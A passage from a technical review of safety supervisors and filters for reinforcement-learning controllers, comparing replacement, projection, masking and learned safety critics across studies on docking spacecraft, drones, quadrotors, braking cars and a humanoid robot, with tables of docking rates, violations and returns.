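| 2D | Projection | Simulated fallback | 95% | 77% | 156 |
| 3D | Replacement | Formula | 94% | 93% | 1 |
| 3D | Replacement | Simulated fallback | 89% | 92% | 1 |
| 3D | Projection | Formula | 89% | 89% | 6 |
| 3D | Projection | Simulated fallback | 3% | 0% | 78 |

Hamilton and colleagues recommend replacement with a formula. They suggest that replacement lets the learner explore freely until the last moment, whereas projection steers it away from the boundary and so gives it less varied experience. Docking rates alone understate how much a policy depends on supervision. In two dimensions, the policies trained with projection still docked in nearly 80% of flights without supervision, but they broke a speed limit about 150 times on the way.

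The result in the last row has a different cause, which is the supervisor itself. It intervened on practically every step, so the policy had no influence on the flight and no amount of training could have helped. While this supervisor was on, three groups of policies with different training had the same average return to four decimal places. Even policies that had learned without a supervisor, and docked in 80% of flights on their own, docked in only 3% under this one.

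The results also give a rough measure of how much docking rates vary by chance. For each of the four supervisors, Hamilton and colleagues trained a separate group of PPO policies without a supervisor or a penalty. In two dimensions, these groups docked in 47%, 37%, 27% and 20% of flights when tested alone, although the paper describes no difference between them. With ten seeds, rates can therefore differ by more than 25 percentage points, apparently by chance. The drop from 92% to 34% is much larger, but the ranking of the supervisors is less secure.

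### Is the reward more important than the supervisor?

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that reward design generally matters more for training than safe exploration, in which a supervisor keeps the learner safe while it learns. The configuration they rate best had no supervisor, only a penalty for breaking the rules. The next table compares reward design and safe exploration, using PPO and the supervisor they recommend. All the figures are from tests with the supervisor off.

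| Training | 2D: docked | 2D: speeding steps | 3D: docked | 3D: speeding steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 132 | 23% | 154 |
| Penalty only | 68% | 1 | 89% | 1 |
| Supervisor only | 83% | 155 | 55% | 134 |
| Both | 89% | 1 | 93% | 1 |

The penalty almost eliminated speeding, while training with a supervisor alone did not reduce it consistently. The docking rates are more mixed, since in two dimensions the supervisor helped more than the penalty. Hamilton and colleagues also rely on the average return, which favours the penalty because they included the safety penalties when scoring every policy, even those trained without them.

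The finding covers only the quality of the finished policy. During training, a learner with only a penalty still breaks the speed limit.

SAC rarely docked under any arrangement. It used reward values that the developers of the docking environments had chosen with PPO in mind. This supports the point about reward design but weakens another of the study's conclusions, that on-policy algorithms gain more from a supervisor.

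### Replacement, projection and masking

In some comparisons, Hamilton and colleagues changed both the method of intervention and the definition of the safe set at once. Krasowski and colleagues kept the safe set fixed and varied only the intervention in a benchmark that accompanies their survey. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to hold a simulated quadrotor, confined to a vertical plane, at a fixed point in gusty air. They trained SAC, TD3, the Q-learning method DQN and two versions of PPO, one for continuous actions and one for a short list of actions, with ten seeds each.

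In the main comparison, the replacement method used a random safe action. Masking needed a new version for continuous actions, which shrinks the policy's whole range of proposals to fit inside a box of safe ones. The box must have the same centre as the full range, so it can leave out many safe actions.

No supervised policy violated the safety rule. Without a supervisor, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC still had violation rates of 94% to 96% on the quadrotor after training. Unsupervised PPO policies that chose from a list of actions, however, had no violations in the final tests and earned as much reward as the best supervised policies.

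Replacement earned the highest reward on average and intervened less often than projection. With SAC, it changed 5% of the proposed actions and earned −0.15, while projection changed 52% and earned −0.20 (higher is better). With TD3, however, masking did best. Projection tends to leave the system at the edge of the safe set, as it did with the braking car, so a few unsafe proposals in a row leave very few safe actions. Small rounding errors also sometimes left the optimiser without a solution, so the supervisor still needed a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection mainly to engineers who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

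Both studies therefore favour replacement, one for how policies perform with the supervisor on and the other for how they perform with it off. Later work makes this finding look less general. Markgraf and colleagues obtained very different returns from the same projection by changing only the learning signal, so projection's poor results may come partly from how the learner handles corrections.

### What to tell the learner after a correction

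Suppose the car's policy proposes +2 m/s² and the supervisor changes it to −0.30. Krasowski and colleagues compare four things the program could then record for the learner:

- +2 earned this reward.
- +2 earned this reward minus a penalty.
- −0.30 earned this reward.
- Both of the last two.

The table gives the quadrotor results for random replacement, with the share of steps on which the supervisor intervened in brackets.

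| Algorithm | Proposed action | Proposed action with penalty | Executed action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
| PPO, list of actions | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.16 (5%) |

The choice of which action to record made little difference for the off-policy algorithms TD3 and SAC. It mattered a great deal for PPO, which is on-policy, because a random replacement may be an action that the current policy would hardly ever choose. When the program recorded executed actions, PPO learned so little that the supervisor had to correct more than 80% of steps.

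Hamilton and colleagues found the same failure on different tasks. PPO policies that learned from executed actions almost never docked, and without the supervisor they kept the pendulum up for an average of only 65 of 200 steps. SAC policies trained the same way balanced it throughout. The warning against recording executed actions for PPO is therefore one of the better-supported results in the field. Könighofer and colleagues' advice to credit the executed action is safer for off-policy methods such as SAC.

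With both replacement and projection, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, averaged over all five algorithms. A constant penalty was enough. However, penalties made A2C worse in the navigation task of Markgraf and colleagues.

### How strict to be

A supervisor can also interfere too much by forbidding risks worth taking. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated delivery drones, both trained with a version of PPO that accepts a mask.

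The first drone shared a small grid with a second drone, and the shield was designed as if the second were trying to hit the first. The shielded learner never crashed, and it reached its final reward in a fraction of the time the unshielded learner took to reach a similar reward. The shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

In the second test, the drone had to pass buildings in a wind that blew it off course on 5% of moves. Könighofer and colleagues used probabilistic shields that calculated collision risk 20 steps ahead and allowed a risk of 0%, 3% or 5%. With the zero-risk shield, the drone took the long way round a building. With no shield, it learned the shortest and narrowest route, close to the walls. With an allowed risk of 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them than the unshielded drone did. It also learned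 faster and collected more reward than with no shield or the zero-risk shield.

The two losing drones did worse for different reasons. The zero-risk shield had removed the best route, so more training could not have helped. The unshielded learner was free to take the same route as the winners but did not find it, so shielding helped with the search. It is unclear how far this result generalizes, because it comes from one map and depends on the collision penalty in the reward. A higher penalty might have pushed the unshielded drone away from the walls too.

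Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024) argue in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that shields with hard limits prevent collisions but hinder exploration and lower the reward. Their own shield, for a wheeled robot, plans a few steps ahead and penalizes closeness to obstacles instead of forbidding it. A second learner adjusts the weight of that penalty as the robot moves. Its input includes the obstacles but not the destination, so it has less to explore before it becomes useful. In simulation, the robot reached more goals than with conventional shields and had fewer collisions than with constrained reinforcement learning. Some collisions still occurred, however. The shield no longer gives a hard guarantee, and safety depends partly on a learned component.

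### When the fallback does most of the work

A record of zero violations also doesn't show which part of the system prevented them. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) trained policies that choose both a command and how long to hold it before measuring the state again. Longer intervals reduce sensing, computation and bandwidth. If the supervisor predicts that the system will tilt too far by the end of the interval, it substitutes a standard controller and the shortest interval allowed. On the pendulum, the learned policy waited 0.397 seconds on average between measurements, nearly twice the interval given by a conventional rule.

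They then fixed the interval at about 0.4 seconds and let the policy learn only the command. The supervisor triggered on 80.6% of steps, so the system in effect became the fallback controller running at its shortest interval. A pendulum near upright falls away with a time constant of about 0.26 seconds, so a command held for 0.4 seconds is often out of date before it ends. Anyone who checked only whether the pendulum stayed up could have concluded that the policy was balancing it, when it was mostly the fallback. The effect was specific to the pendulum. Fixing the interval made almost no difference on a cart balancing a pole, and it shortened a planar quadrotor's average interval by only 4.3%.

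Without the supervisor, the average interval in the study fell by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, depending on the task. The test also removed the penalty for interventions, so it can't separate the supervisor's effect from the penalty's, even though the drop seems to contradict the view that the reward matters more.

Haroon and colleagues also replaced the supervisor with an adjustable penalty on the same predicted violations. The supervisor's hard override helped a great deal on the three simpler tasks, where the penalized learner's intervals were 21% to 52% shorter and its violation rates reached 35%. It did not help on a quadrotor with twelve state variables, where the penalized learner had no violations and slightly longer intervals than the supervised one.

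PPO did badly here. Its best average interval on the pendulum was about 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.397 seconds for DQN. Haroon and colleagues suggest that off-policy methods learn more from rare, heavy penalties because they can replay them. The 2022 finding that on-policy methods gain more from supervision therefore does not hold in general, and the best algorithm seems to depend on the task and the reward.

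### Is dependence a defect?

Hamilton and colleagues treat dependence on the supervisor as a defect and rank training methods by how well the policy performs without it. Könighofer and colleagues see less need for independence. A shield enforces its rules whenever the system runs, so the agent may not need to learn them, and a simpler reward may then be enough and speed up learning. On this view, no one should fly the system without its supervisor, which is the condition that produced the 34% docking rate.

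Training a policy not to depend on its supervisor can lower its performance when the supervisor stays on. In two-dimensional docking with the supervisor on, PPO policies trained without a penalty docked more often than penalized policies under three of the four supervisors. The largest gap was 92% against 73%. In three dimensions, however, the penalty raised the docking rate from between 50% and 68% to about 90% under every supervisor that worked.

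Dependence on the supervisor is risky because the supervisor may be absent or wrong. Suppose that one intervention in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, independently of the others. A policy that needs 137 interventions per flight then has a 1.4% chance of a serious failure on each flight, compared with one in ten million for a policy that needs one intervention per thousand flights, even though both have the same formal guarantee. The dependent policy also spends more time at the edge of the safe set, where a small model error matters most.

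Dependence is therefore harmless only if the people who operate and maintain the system can promise that the supervisor will stay in place and be right nearly every time it acts. They also need to know how often the policy relies on the supervisor, which they can learn by testing the policy with the supervisor off and counting interventions with it on. If they expect to remove the supervisor later, they can phase it out, as Carr and colleagues did.

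### When the supervisor and the simulator share the same equations

In most of these experiments, the supervisor's model was correct because the researchers had also built the simulated world it described. Krasowski and colleagues drew the quadrotor's gusts from the same range they had used to compute the safe set. Könighofer and colleagues computed their shields from the grid and wind probabilities that governed the simulated flight. Haroon and colleagues instead gave their supervisor a simplified linear model, while the simulator computed the full motion. In separate tests, they changed the simulated masses by up to 30% without changing the supervisor's settings, and the supervised policies stayed stable.

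When the simulator matches the model, zero violations mainly confirm that the program implements the theorem correctly. That is worth checking, and such simulations can also reveal dependence on the supervisor, poor learning or a supervisor that blocks everything. They cannot show that the model fits a real machine, even with more random seeds.

Suppose the supervisor and the simulator both assume that the car brakes at 5 m/s², but the real car brakes at only 4 m/s². The simulated car could complete a million trips without touching the wall. On the road, at 20 m and 12 m/s, the supervisor would approve an acceleration of −0.30 m/s² as before. Half a second later, the car would have 14.0 m left and need 17.6 m to stop.

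Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real systems if engineers use a simplified model with an added disturbance and check that it covers the behaviour they have recorded. However, this check can miss behaviour that was never recorded. For example, if the recordings include no hard braking on a wet road, they will not show how much longer the car takes to stop there.

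## Studies of supervisors whose model is wrong or learned from data

On a wet road, the braking car may manage only 4 m/s² while its supervisor still assumes 5. At 12 m/s with 20 m left, the car can still stop, because full braking takes 18 m. But the supervisor changes the policy's +2 m/s² only to −0.30, as it would on a dry road. Half a second later, the car is moving at 11.85 m/s with 14.04 m left, and full braking can only reduce the impact speed to about 5.3 m/s.

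No measurement reveals the mistake in time. The car can brake at 0.30 m/s² on either road, so the first step matches the supervisor's prediction. In the second step, the supervisor commands full braking and the car slows to 9.85 m/s instead of the predicted 9.35 m/s, but by then the crash has been unavoidable for at least half a second.

If the engineers had assumed 4 m/s² from the start, the supervisor would have changed the proposal to −2.59 m/s². That is safe on both roads, but much harder braking than a dry road requires. Engineers who don't want braking this hard on every road can let the supervisor learn from data, but the learned part can be wrong too.

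### Three sources of error

In the weak-brakes example, the error is in the dynamics, the part of the model that predicts what an action will do. The supervisor can also be wrong about the current state. Suppose the brakes deliver the full 5 m/s² but the range reading is half a second old. The car has travelled 6 m in that time, so when the reading is 20 m, only 14 m are left, and the car needs 14.4 m to stop.

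The third source is the specification. If the engineers list only hitting the wall as a failure, the supervisor can predict every movement correctly and still let the car hit a pedestrian standing 3 m in front of the wall.

Errors in the supervisor's dynamics model or state estimate eventually make its predictions disagree with measurements, sometimes early enough to prevent a failure. A specification that omits a type of failure causes no such disagreement, so a person has to notice the omission.

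### Models that estimate their own uncertainty

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* describes a supervisor that learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process. Like Bastani's filter, it simulates the proposal and then the fallback controller, but it predicts an ellipsoid of states at each step instead of a single point. The ellipsoids are larger where data are scarce. The supervisor passes the proposal if every ellipsoid avoids the failure set and the last one lies inside a set in which the fallback can keep the system. If the car had only braked gently before, its predicted stopping points would cover a long stretch of road, and the supervisor would brake early.

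On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 per step guarantees a 90% probability of staying safe over 1,000 steps. Like the Gaussian-process bound of Cheng and colleagues, the theorem assumes the stated uncertainty is accurate. It also assumes smooth dynamics, predictions that are close to normally distributed, and a valid fallback with a known safe set. For Hopper, the fallback came from a linear approximation of the simulator's own dynamics.

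By the end of training, the supervised system had no violations in any of ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. On Hopper the supervisor intervened at every step, so the fallback accounts for the lack of violations there. In some tasks, violations occurred early in training because the Gaussian process needs data before its uncertainty estimates become accurate. The reduction in reward varied by task. In one cart task the supervised policy scored 31 points, while a form of constrained reinforcement learning scored 152 and was safe 98% of the time.

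*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that needs neither a fallback nor a known safe set. It trains seven neural networks to predict the next state and treats disagreement among them as a sign of too little data. A filter then learns entirely inside this model. It gains 1 point per step and loses 100 if the simulated system fails or reaches a state where the networks disagree too much. For the car, the filter would output a cut-off, such as "accelerate at no more than −0.30 m/s²", and training discourages cut-offs that are stricter than necessary. The policy then practises with the filter in place in the real environment, which in these tests is another simulator. The new data reduce the disagreement, so the next filter can be less strict.

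In one test of Dyna-SAuR, a cart had to carry an upright pole almost to the end of its track. Each of the ten training runs had at most one failure. On this task and on Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the methods Eisele and colleagues compared it with.

The proofs cover how the filter describes its cut-offs and how long the simulated system can be expected to survive, but not whether the real system is safe. Safety carries over to the real system only if the model is accurate wherever the networks agree. Eisele and colleagues checked this for the cart on two slices through its four-dimensional state space, using models from the first five rounds of one training run. Wherever the networks agreed, the one-step prediction error was below 0.01. This is good evidence for that cart, but nobody could check a robot with a 17-dimensional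 state space as thoroughly.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

Networks all trained on dry roads can predict the same wrong stopping distance. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) calls such networks "confidently wrong" and shows how a filter that relies on disagreement between networks can miss the error.

Some studies examine safety filters built on world models. A world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. One network learns from labelled examples which latent states count as failures, and another learns a safety value through simulated trial and error in the world model. All three components are learned from data, and each is a possible source of error.

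In the first test, a simulated car had to avoid obstacles and entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Two existing filters, UNISafe and ACoFi, failed to prevent a crash. UNISafe monitors disagreement among networks, which was no higher inside the zone than outside. ACoFi becomes stricter when its safety value conflicts with the target used to train that value, but both came from the same wrong model and did not conflict until it was too late.

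Cao and Bansal compare the prediction with what the camera sees next. If ẑₜ is the predicted latent state and zₜ the one inferred from the new image, the error is eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖. For the next step, the filter uses the worst safety value near the prediction:

V̄ = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑₜ₊₁‖ ≤ q.

The radius q is a quantile of past errors. In the tests, the filter raised the quantile level by 4 percentage points whenever the error exceeded q and lowered it by 1 point otherwise. These adjustments balance when the error exceeds q on one step in five. The filter starts q at an upper limit set by calibration runs. The error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

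Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings of their simulated robot arm, there is at least a 95% probability that it does so on no more than a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of steps, where T is the number of steps. The theorem does not limit failures, since the error could exceed the radius on exactly the steps that lead to a collision. It also requires the new run to resemble the calibration runs statistically, which may not hold once the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal state that the method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

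The simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures. When the researchers delayed the images or changed the model's time step, UNISafe had fewer failures than the new filter, but often because it had stalled the arm. The new filter completed more tasks.

Cao and Bansal also replayed recorded commands on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They tested four filters on 20 recordings of failed throws and 20 of successful ones, in each of three conditions (480 runs). When the images were about two-thirds of a second old, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the others.

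This method helps when the model's errors can be detected before they become dangerous. It would probably not have saved the car on the wet road. Gentle braking causes no prediction error, so a long, uneventful drive would have reduced the radius before the first hard stop.

### A certificate that needs the model back

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, learn a filter in a form that allows a proof afterwards. They consider linear systems, in which action u takes the system from state x to Ax + Bu. A predictive filter for such a system finds its plan y by solving a quadratic program:

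minimise ½yᵀPy + qᵀy subject to Hy + Wx + c ≥ 0.

Engineers normally calculate H, W and c from A and B. Yin and colleagues instead learn them with reinforcement learning, penalizing broken limits and changes to the proposal.

After training, a program looks for a state in the proposed safe set and a policy proposal for which the filter's action would take the system out of the set. If the program proves that no such pair exists, the system stays in the set whatever the policy proposes. The exact search is very hard, so Yin and colleagues suggest solving a simplified version, which may fail to certify a safe filter but will not certify an unsafe one.

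The certificate requires the model, A and B, even though training did not need it, because the program must predict where each action leads. A certificate computed for brakes that decelerate at 5 m/s² does not cover brakes that decelerate at 4 m/s². The theorem also assumes that there are no disturbances and that the quadratic program is solved to completion, although about ten iterations gave good results in practice. Yin and colleagues explain how to obtain the certificate but do not report one for any filter they trained.

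The evidence for those filters is therefore empirical. In 100 simulated episodes per condition, the system never broke a limit with any of them. On a cart balancing a pole, with the noisiest controller, the system broke its limits on 85% of steps without a filter and on 10% with an ordinary neural network as the filter. The learned quadratic program also needed about 36 times less computation per step than a conventional predictive filter.

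In one condition, the cart broke its limits on 68% of steps with the conventional filter and on 23% without any filter. The filter used a linear approximation of the motion that the simulator computed in full, but it also failed with the noisiest controller on a simpler system where its model was exact. A predictive filter with an exact model, a valid terminal set and a feasible start should not fail, so the results may reflect how this filter was set up more than how model-based filters perform in general.

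### Safety critics

Other filters use a safety critic, a network that estimates how dangerous an action is. Reachability analysis calculates a similar quantity from equations, but a critic learns it from observed transitions, much as Q-learning learns the value of an action.

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary Q-learning with a special reward. Each step outside the failure set earns up to 1 point, and entering the set incurs a penalty. If the penalty were fixed, a state from which failure is certain could still have a high value, because later penalties are discounted more. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a penalty of 100 points that arrives after 200 steps counts for only 13 at the start, while the steps before it can earn 87. Sue and colleagues make the penalty grow during the episode to cancel the discount, so that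 values are positive for states from which the system can stay safe and negative for states from which failure is certain.

Sue and colleagues prove that a filter based on these values keeps the system safe if the values are exact. They acknowledge that the guarantee is lost with a trained network, which only approximates the values. They recommend raising the threshold above zero to make the filter more cautious, so in practice safety depends on whoever tunes the threshold. They tested the filter in simulation and on a soft robotic limb.

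*Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) trains one network to estimate the safety value and another to estimate how fast each action changes it. The filter then solves the same kind of quadratic program as a control barrier function filter, but without a model. The proof of convergence to the reachability solution covers only an idealized version of the method. On a simple system, the results with real networks closely matched the exact solution. If no action satisfies the safety condition, the filter chooses the one that raises the estimated safety value fastest. After training, no such case occurred in a million checks on each of three systems, but about 2,300 occurred on Hopper.

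In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train several critics to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay on its feet for a fixed number of time steps. They label each recorded state by what happened next and give more weight to failures that followed soon after. Failures become rare as the policy improves, and the critics could forget them, so the researchers store failures separately and keep reusing them. The safety filter uses the most pessimistic critic's prediction. In simulation, the robot had fewer serious failures under pushes, noisy actions and changes of terrain.

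This critic outputs an estimated probability, not a bound. Its labels also depend on the policy in control at the time, since a better policy might have recovered where that one fell. Looking further ahead catches more delayed failures, but Ju and colleagues found that it also makes the critic harder to train and sometimes too cautious.

### FAITH, a learned filter for a humanoid robot

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, apply a safety critic to a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Their critic estimates Q(s, a), the greatest harm that will follow action a in state s if all later actions are as safe as possible. Harm is a number h(s) that is positive inside the failure set and larger for worse violations. For the car, it could be the distance past the face of the wall. The critic learns from the equation

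Q(s, a) = max{ h(s), minₐ′ Q(s′, a′) },

which is the reachability recursion with the sign reversed and with an observed next state s′ in place of a predicted one. A second network, the backup actor, learns which action minimises the predicted harm.

The filter is a third network, which turns the proposed action aₚ into the executed action a. In training it minimises

‖a − aₚ‖² + λ max{ 0, Q(s, a) + δ }.

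The first term keeps the action close to the proposed one, and the second penalizes predicted harm, with a small margin δ. As the weight λ grows, the result approaches projection onto the actions that the critic predicts are safe. The network outputs the action directly, without solving an optimisation problem at every step. The policy trains with this filter in place, and its reward contains no safety term.

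The same formula applies when no action is safe, as for the car at 11.85 m/s on the wet road, where an ordinary projection has no solution. With a large λ, the harm term dominates and the filter chooses an action close to the least harmful one. If the chosen action minimises the formula exactly, its predicted harm exceeds the lowest possible by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between any two actions, because switching to the least harmful action could increase the first term by at most D². For accelerations between −5 and +2, D is 7, so with λ = 1,000 the predicted harm is at most 0.05 m above the minimum. The bound does not cover actual harm, since the prediction may be wrong.

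In the main test, a simulated Unitree G1 robot had to walk at a commanded speed and keep every part of its body out of regions that represented people. Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with a barrier function that treats the robot as a disc that can change its velocity instantly.

| Filter | Safe runs | Failures in 4,096 runs | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 804 | 2,428 |
| Barrier function, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2 | 2,182 |
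| Barrier function, gain 1 | 99.71% | 12 | 2,362 |
| Barrier function, gain 5 | 94.80% | 213 | 2,373 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2 | 2,365 |

FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return. Its two failures must be errors of the filter, since the robot started every run standing still outside the regions it had to avoid and could have stayed there. The crude barrier function was just as safe at low gain, so FAITH's advantage was in performance. Part of that advantage probably comes from training the policy with the filter in place, which Zhang and colleagues did only for FAITH. In a simpler driving task, FAITH's return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when they trained the policy without the filter.

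In a second test, a push at the start made some violations hard or impossible to avoid. The robot stayed safe in 85.5% of runs with FAITH and 84.5% with the best barrier function, a difference that could be due to chance. FAITH earned less reward because the robot gave up its balance to stay clear of the protected region. After a hard push, it fell away from the region. The reward had no term for falling in that direction, although the task reward did penalize impacts on the robot's head and hands.

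This behaviour depends on how safety is specified. Zhang and colleagues define safety as protecting people, so a fall does not count as a failure. They measure harm by how far the robot enters a region, without including the force of a collision or the injury it would cause.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the controller on a real G1, with boxes marking the protected region. After a light push the robot regained its balance, and after a strong one it fell away from the boxes onto its legs and torso. They reported no statistics for these demonstrations. The laser scanner updated ten times a second and the controller ran 50 times a second, so it used each scan for about five steps. They did not measure the effect of such delays.

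They apply the theorem of Oh and colleagues to show that a perfect filter would preserve the best safe return, but they state that this doesn't guarantee the same for the controller they deployed, because the critic discounts distant harm, λ is finite, and all the networks contain errors. Safety can depend heavily on λ. On a simple system with limits on position and acceleration, FAITH was safe in every run that started from a safe state, but in only 0.01% of them when λ was a quarter of its maximum.

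### Failures during the supervisor's own training

A supervisor that learns to recognise danger usually needs examples of failure, or at least data from a period without protection.

| Method | Data | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery-based shielding | Supervised operation | Some, before the uncertainty estimates became accurate |
| Dyna-SAuR, Eisele and colleagues | 30,000 unrestricted steps for the cart and 4 million for Walker, then filtered operation | At most one per run for the cart, counted after the unrestricted steps |
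| World-model filter, Cao and Bansal | 3,000 simulated and 500 real runs with robot arms | 1,286 simulated and 150 real |
| Learned quadratic program, Yin and colleagues | Simulated trial and error | Not counted |
| Deep QP Safety Filter, Kim and Kim | Simulated trial and error | Fewer than the methods compared, but not zero |
| FAITH, Zhang and colleagues | Simulated trial and error, including stored violations | Not counted |

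The counts aren't comparable, since a dropped tomato costs little and a fallen humanoid may cost a great deal. The Dyna-SAuR figures also depend heavily on where the count starts. Walker's unrestricted data contain 100 times as many steps as one round of filtered training. Eisele and colleagues note that recorded data from any earlier controller could replace the unrestricted data, which would help a company that already operates such a machine.

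### Is a learned supervisor still a separate check?

A supervisor adds the most protection when it and the policy fail for different reasons. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action on one step in 100 and the supervisor misses one dangerous action in 100. If the errors are independent, a dangerous action gets past the supervisor on one step in 10,000. That rises to one step in 100 if every dangerous action the policy proposes is one the supervisor misses.

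FAITH partly separates the policy from the filter by using different networks and training the policy on rewards and the filter on harm. Zhang and colleagues froze a trained filter and trained a new policy with it. Safety stayed at or near 100% in both tasks where they tried this, so what the filter had learned was not limited to the first policy's behavior.

But the policy and the critic learned in the same simulator, so an error in its physics affects both. If the simulator never included a wet road, the policy may approach the wall too fast and the critic may rate the approach as safe. Training can also make the policy's errors coincide with the filter's, because it reinforces any high-reward action that the filter wrongly allows. This may have happened in the test with a quarter of the maximum λ, where the reward was highest outside the safe region. With the weaker filter, the policy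 collected more reward and left the region in nearly every run.

How well a supervisor works depends on where its information comes from. ACoFi compared two numbers derived from the same world model and missed the slippery zone, while Cao and Bansal compared a prediction with a new image and detected it. The humanoid's crude barrier function came from hand-written equations, so it did not depend on the policy's training data, and it was as safe as the learned filter in the walking test. A learned supervisor can gain some of this independence if engineers train it in a different simulator or test it on recordings that neither it nor the policy has seen.

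A written model is also easier to correct. The braking deceleration of 5 m/s² is a number in a file. A brake engineer can read it, measure the brakes on a wet road and change it to 4. In a critic trained on dry roads, the same assumption is spread across thousands of network weights. Whoever chose the training roads is responsible for it, and may not know they made an assumption about brakes.

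## Trials on hardware and records of systems in service

Trials on hardware can expose errors in a supervisor's model that would not appear in a simulator built on the same equations. Most trials are short because people have to build, monitor and repair the machine. Systems in service run for much longer, but their operators decide what to publish, and few of these systems match the design studied in the laboratory.

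### A quadrotor that checks its model in flight

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, flew small four-rotor helicopters that had to follow a changing target height without touching the floor or a ceiling at 2.8 m. The policy was a simple linear rule that turned errors in height and speed into a thrust command, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its weights during the flight. The supervisor used reachability with a model of only two variables, height and vertical speed v:

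dv/dt = k·u + k₀ + g + e(s).

Here u is the thrust command, from 0 to 1, and g is gravity, −9.8 m/s². The researchers found the constants k and k₀ by standing the vehicle on a scale and measuring how much the reading fell as the thrust rose. The term e(s) stands for everything the model leaves out, and the supervisor initially used bounds of −1.5 and +1.5 m/s² for it.

The floor corresponds to the wall in the braking example. Suppose full thrust decelerates a falling vehicle at 5 m/s² in still air. The supervisor assumes only 3.5 m/s², so if the vehicle is falling at 2 m/s, it applies full thrust at 0.57 m above the floor instead of 0.40 m.

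In the first flight, all the policy's weights started at zero, so it commanded no thrust and the vehicle dropped. At the edge of the safe set the supervisor applied full thrust, and the vehicle stopped a little above the floor. For a while the two controllers alternated rapidly there. Because the learning algorithm was on-policy, it gained little while the supervisor was flying. After about 40 seconds the policy climbed towards its target, and after 60 it roughly followed the target, with the supervisor intervening only during fast descents. The vehicle never crashed. Fisac and colleagues plot the interventions but do not report how many there were.

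The next two flights added a check on the model. The policy could act only while the vehicle was inside the safe set and λ(s) was above a threshold. Here λ(s) is the probability, given all measurements so far, that the disturbance at the current state lies in the assumed range. Suppose the range is ±2 m/s² and the first estimate of the disturbance is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so λ is about 95%. A few measurements in moving air then shift the estimate to 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and λ falls to 79%. With a threshold of 90%, the safety controller takes over even though no measurement has left the range.

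This check gives only a local guarantee that, with probability at least λ(s), the safety controller will not let the safety value V fall in the next moment. Fisac and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that the vehicle stays in the safe set if the assumed range is right along one whole contour of V between the vehicle and the edge of the set, even if it is wrong elsewhere. For the car, V is the spare distance. If the brakes perform as assumed in every state with exactly 2 m to spare, a supervisor that brakes fully there never lets V fall below 2 m, even if the model is wrong closer to the wall. The flights used the local check because calculating the probability for a whole contour takes too much computation.

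In the second flight, the supervisor also learned its disturbance range from data. After 10 seconds it fitted a Gaussian process, and 2 seconds later it had a new safe set, which was too large because it was based on so few measurements. The vehicle soon encountered disturbances near the edge of the new range. λ fell, and the safety controller took over several times and kept the vehicle away from the floor. A second update, with 20 seconds of data, gave a smaller safe set, and the model check did not interrupt the policy again.

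In the third flight, the researchers deliberately exposed the vehicle to conditions its model did not cover. After about 45 seconds they switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards. The vehicle used some of its thrust to hold its position against the wind, which disturbed its vertical motion. It hit the ground repeatedly without the model check, but with the check it stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

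That comparison is the most direct hardware evidence that a supervisor can detect a failing model in time, although it consists of one published trajectory for each version. The fan suited the method because its effect grew towards the floor, so the vehicle could measure the change while it still had room to retreat. The car on the wet road gets no such warning, because it responds to gentle braking in the same way on wet and dry roads. Fisac and colleagues' analysis also assumes, for simplicity, that the disturbance does not depend on the command, and weak brakes violate that assumption. In the flight tests, a motion-capture system supplied the vehicle's position, so the tests covered the dynamics model but not state estimation.

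Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the largest gap between their model's predictions and a small quadrotor's motion, and built this gap into their filter. But they also had to soften the limits on the quadrotor's state to complete the real flights.

### A racing car that learned on the track

Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, trained a car one-tenth the size of a Formula 1 car without first training it in simulation. The policy, a small neural network trained with TD3, received 20 distances from a laser scanner and chose a steering angle ten times a second. The car drove at a constant 2 m/s.

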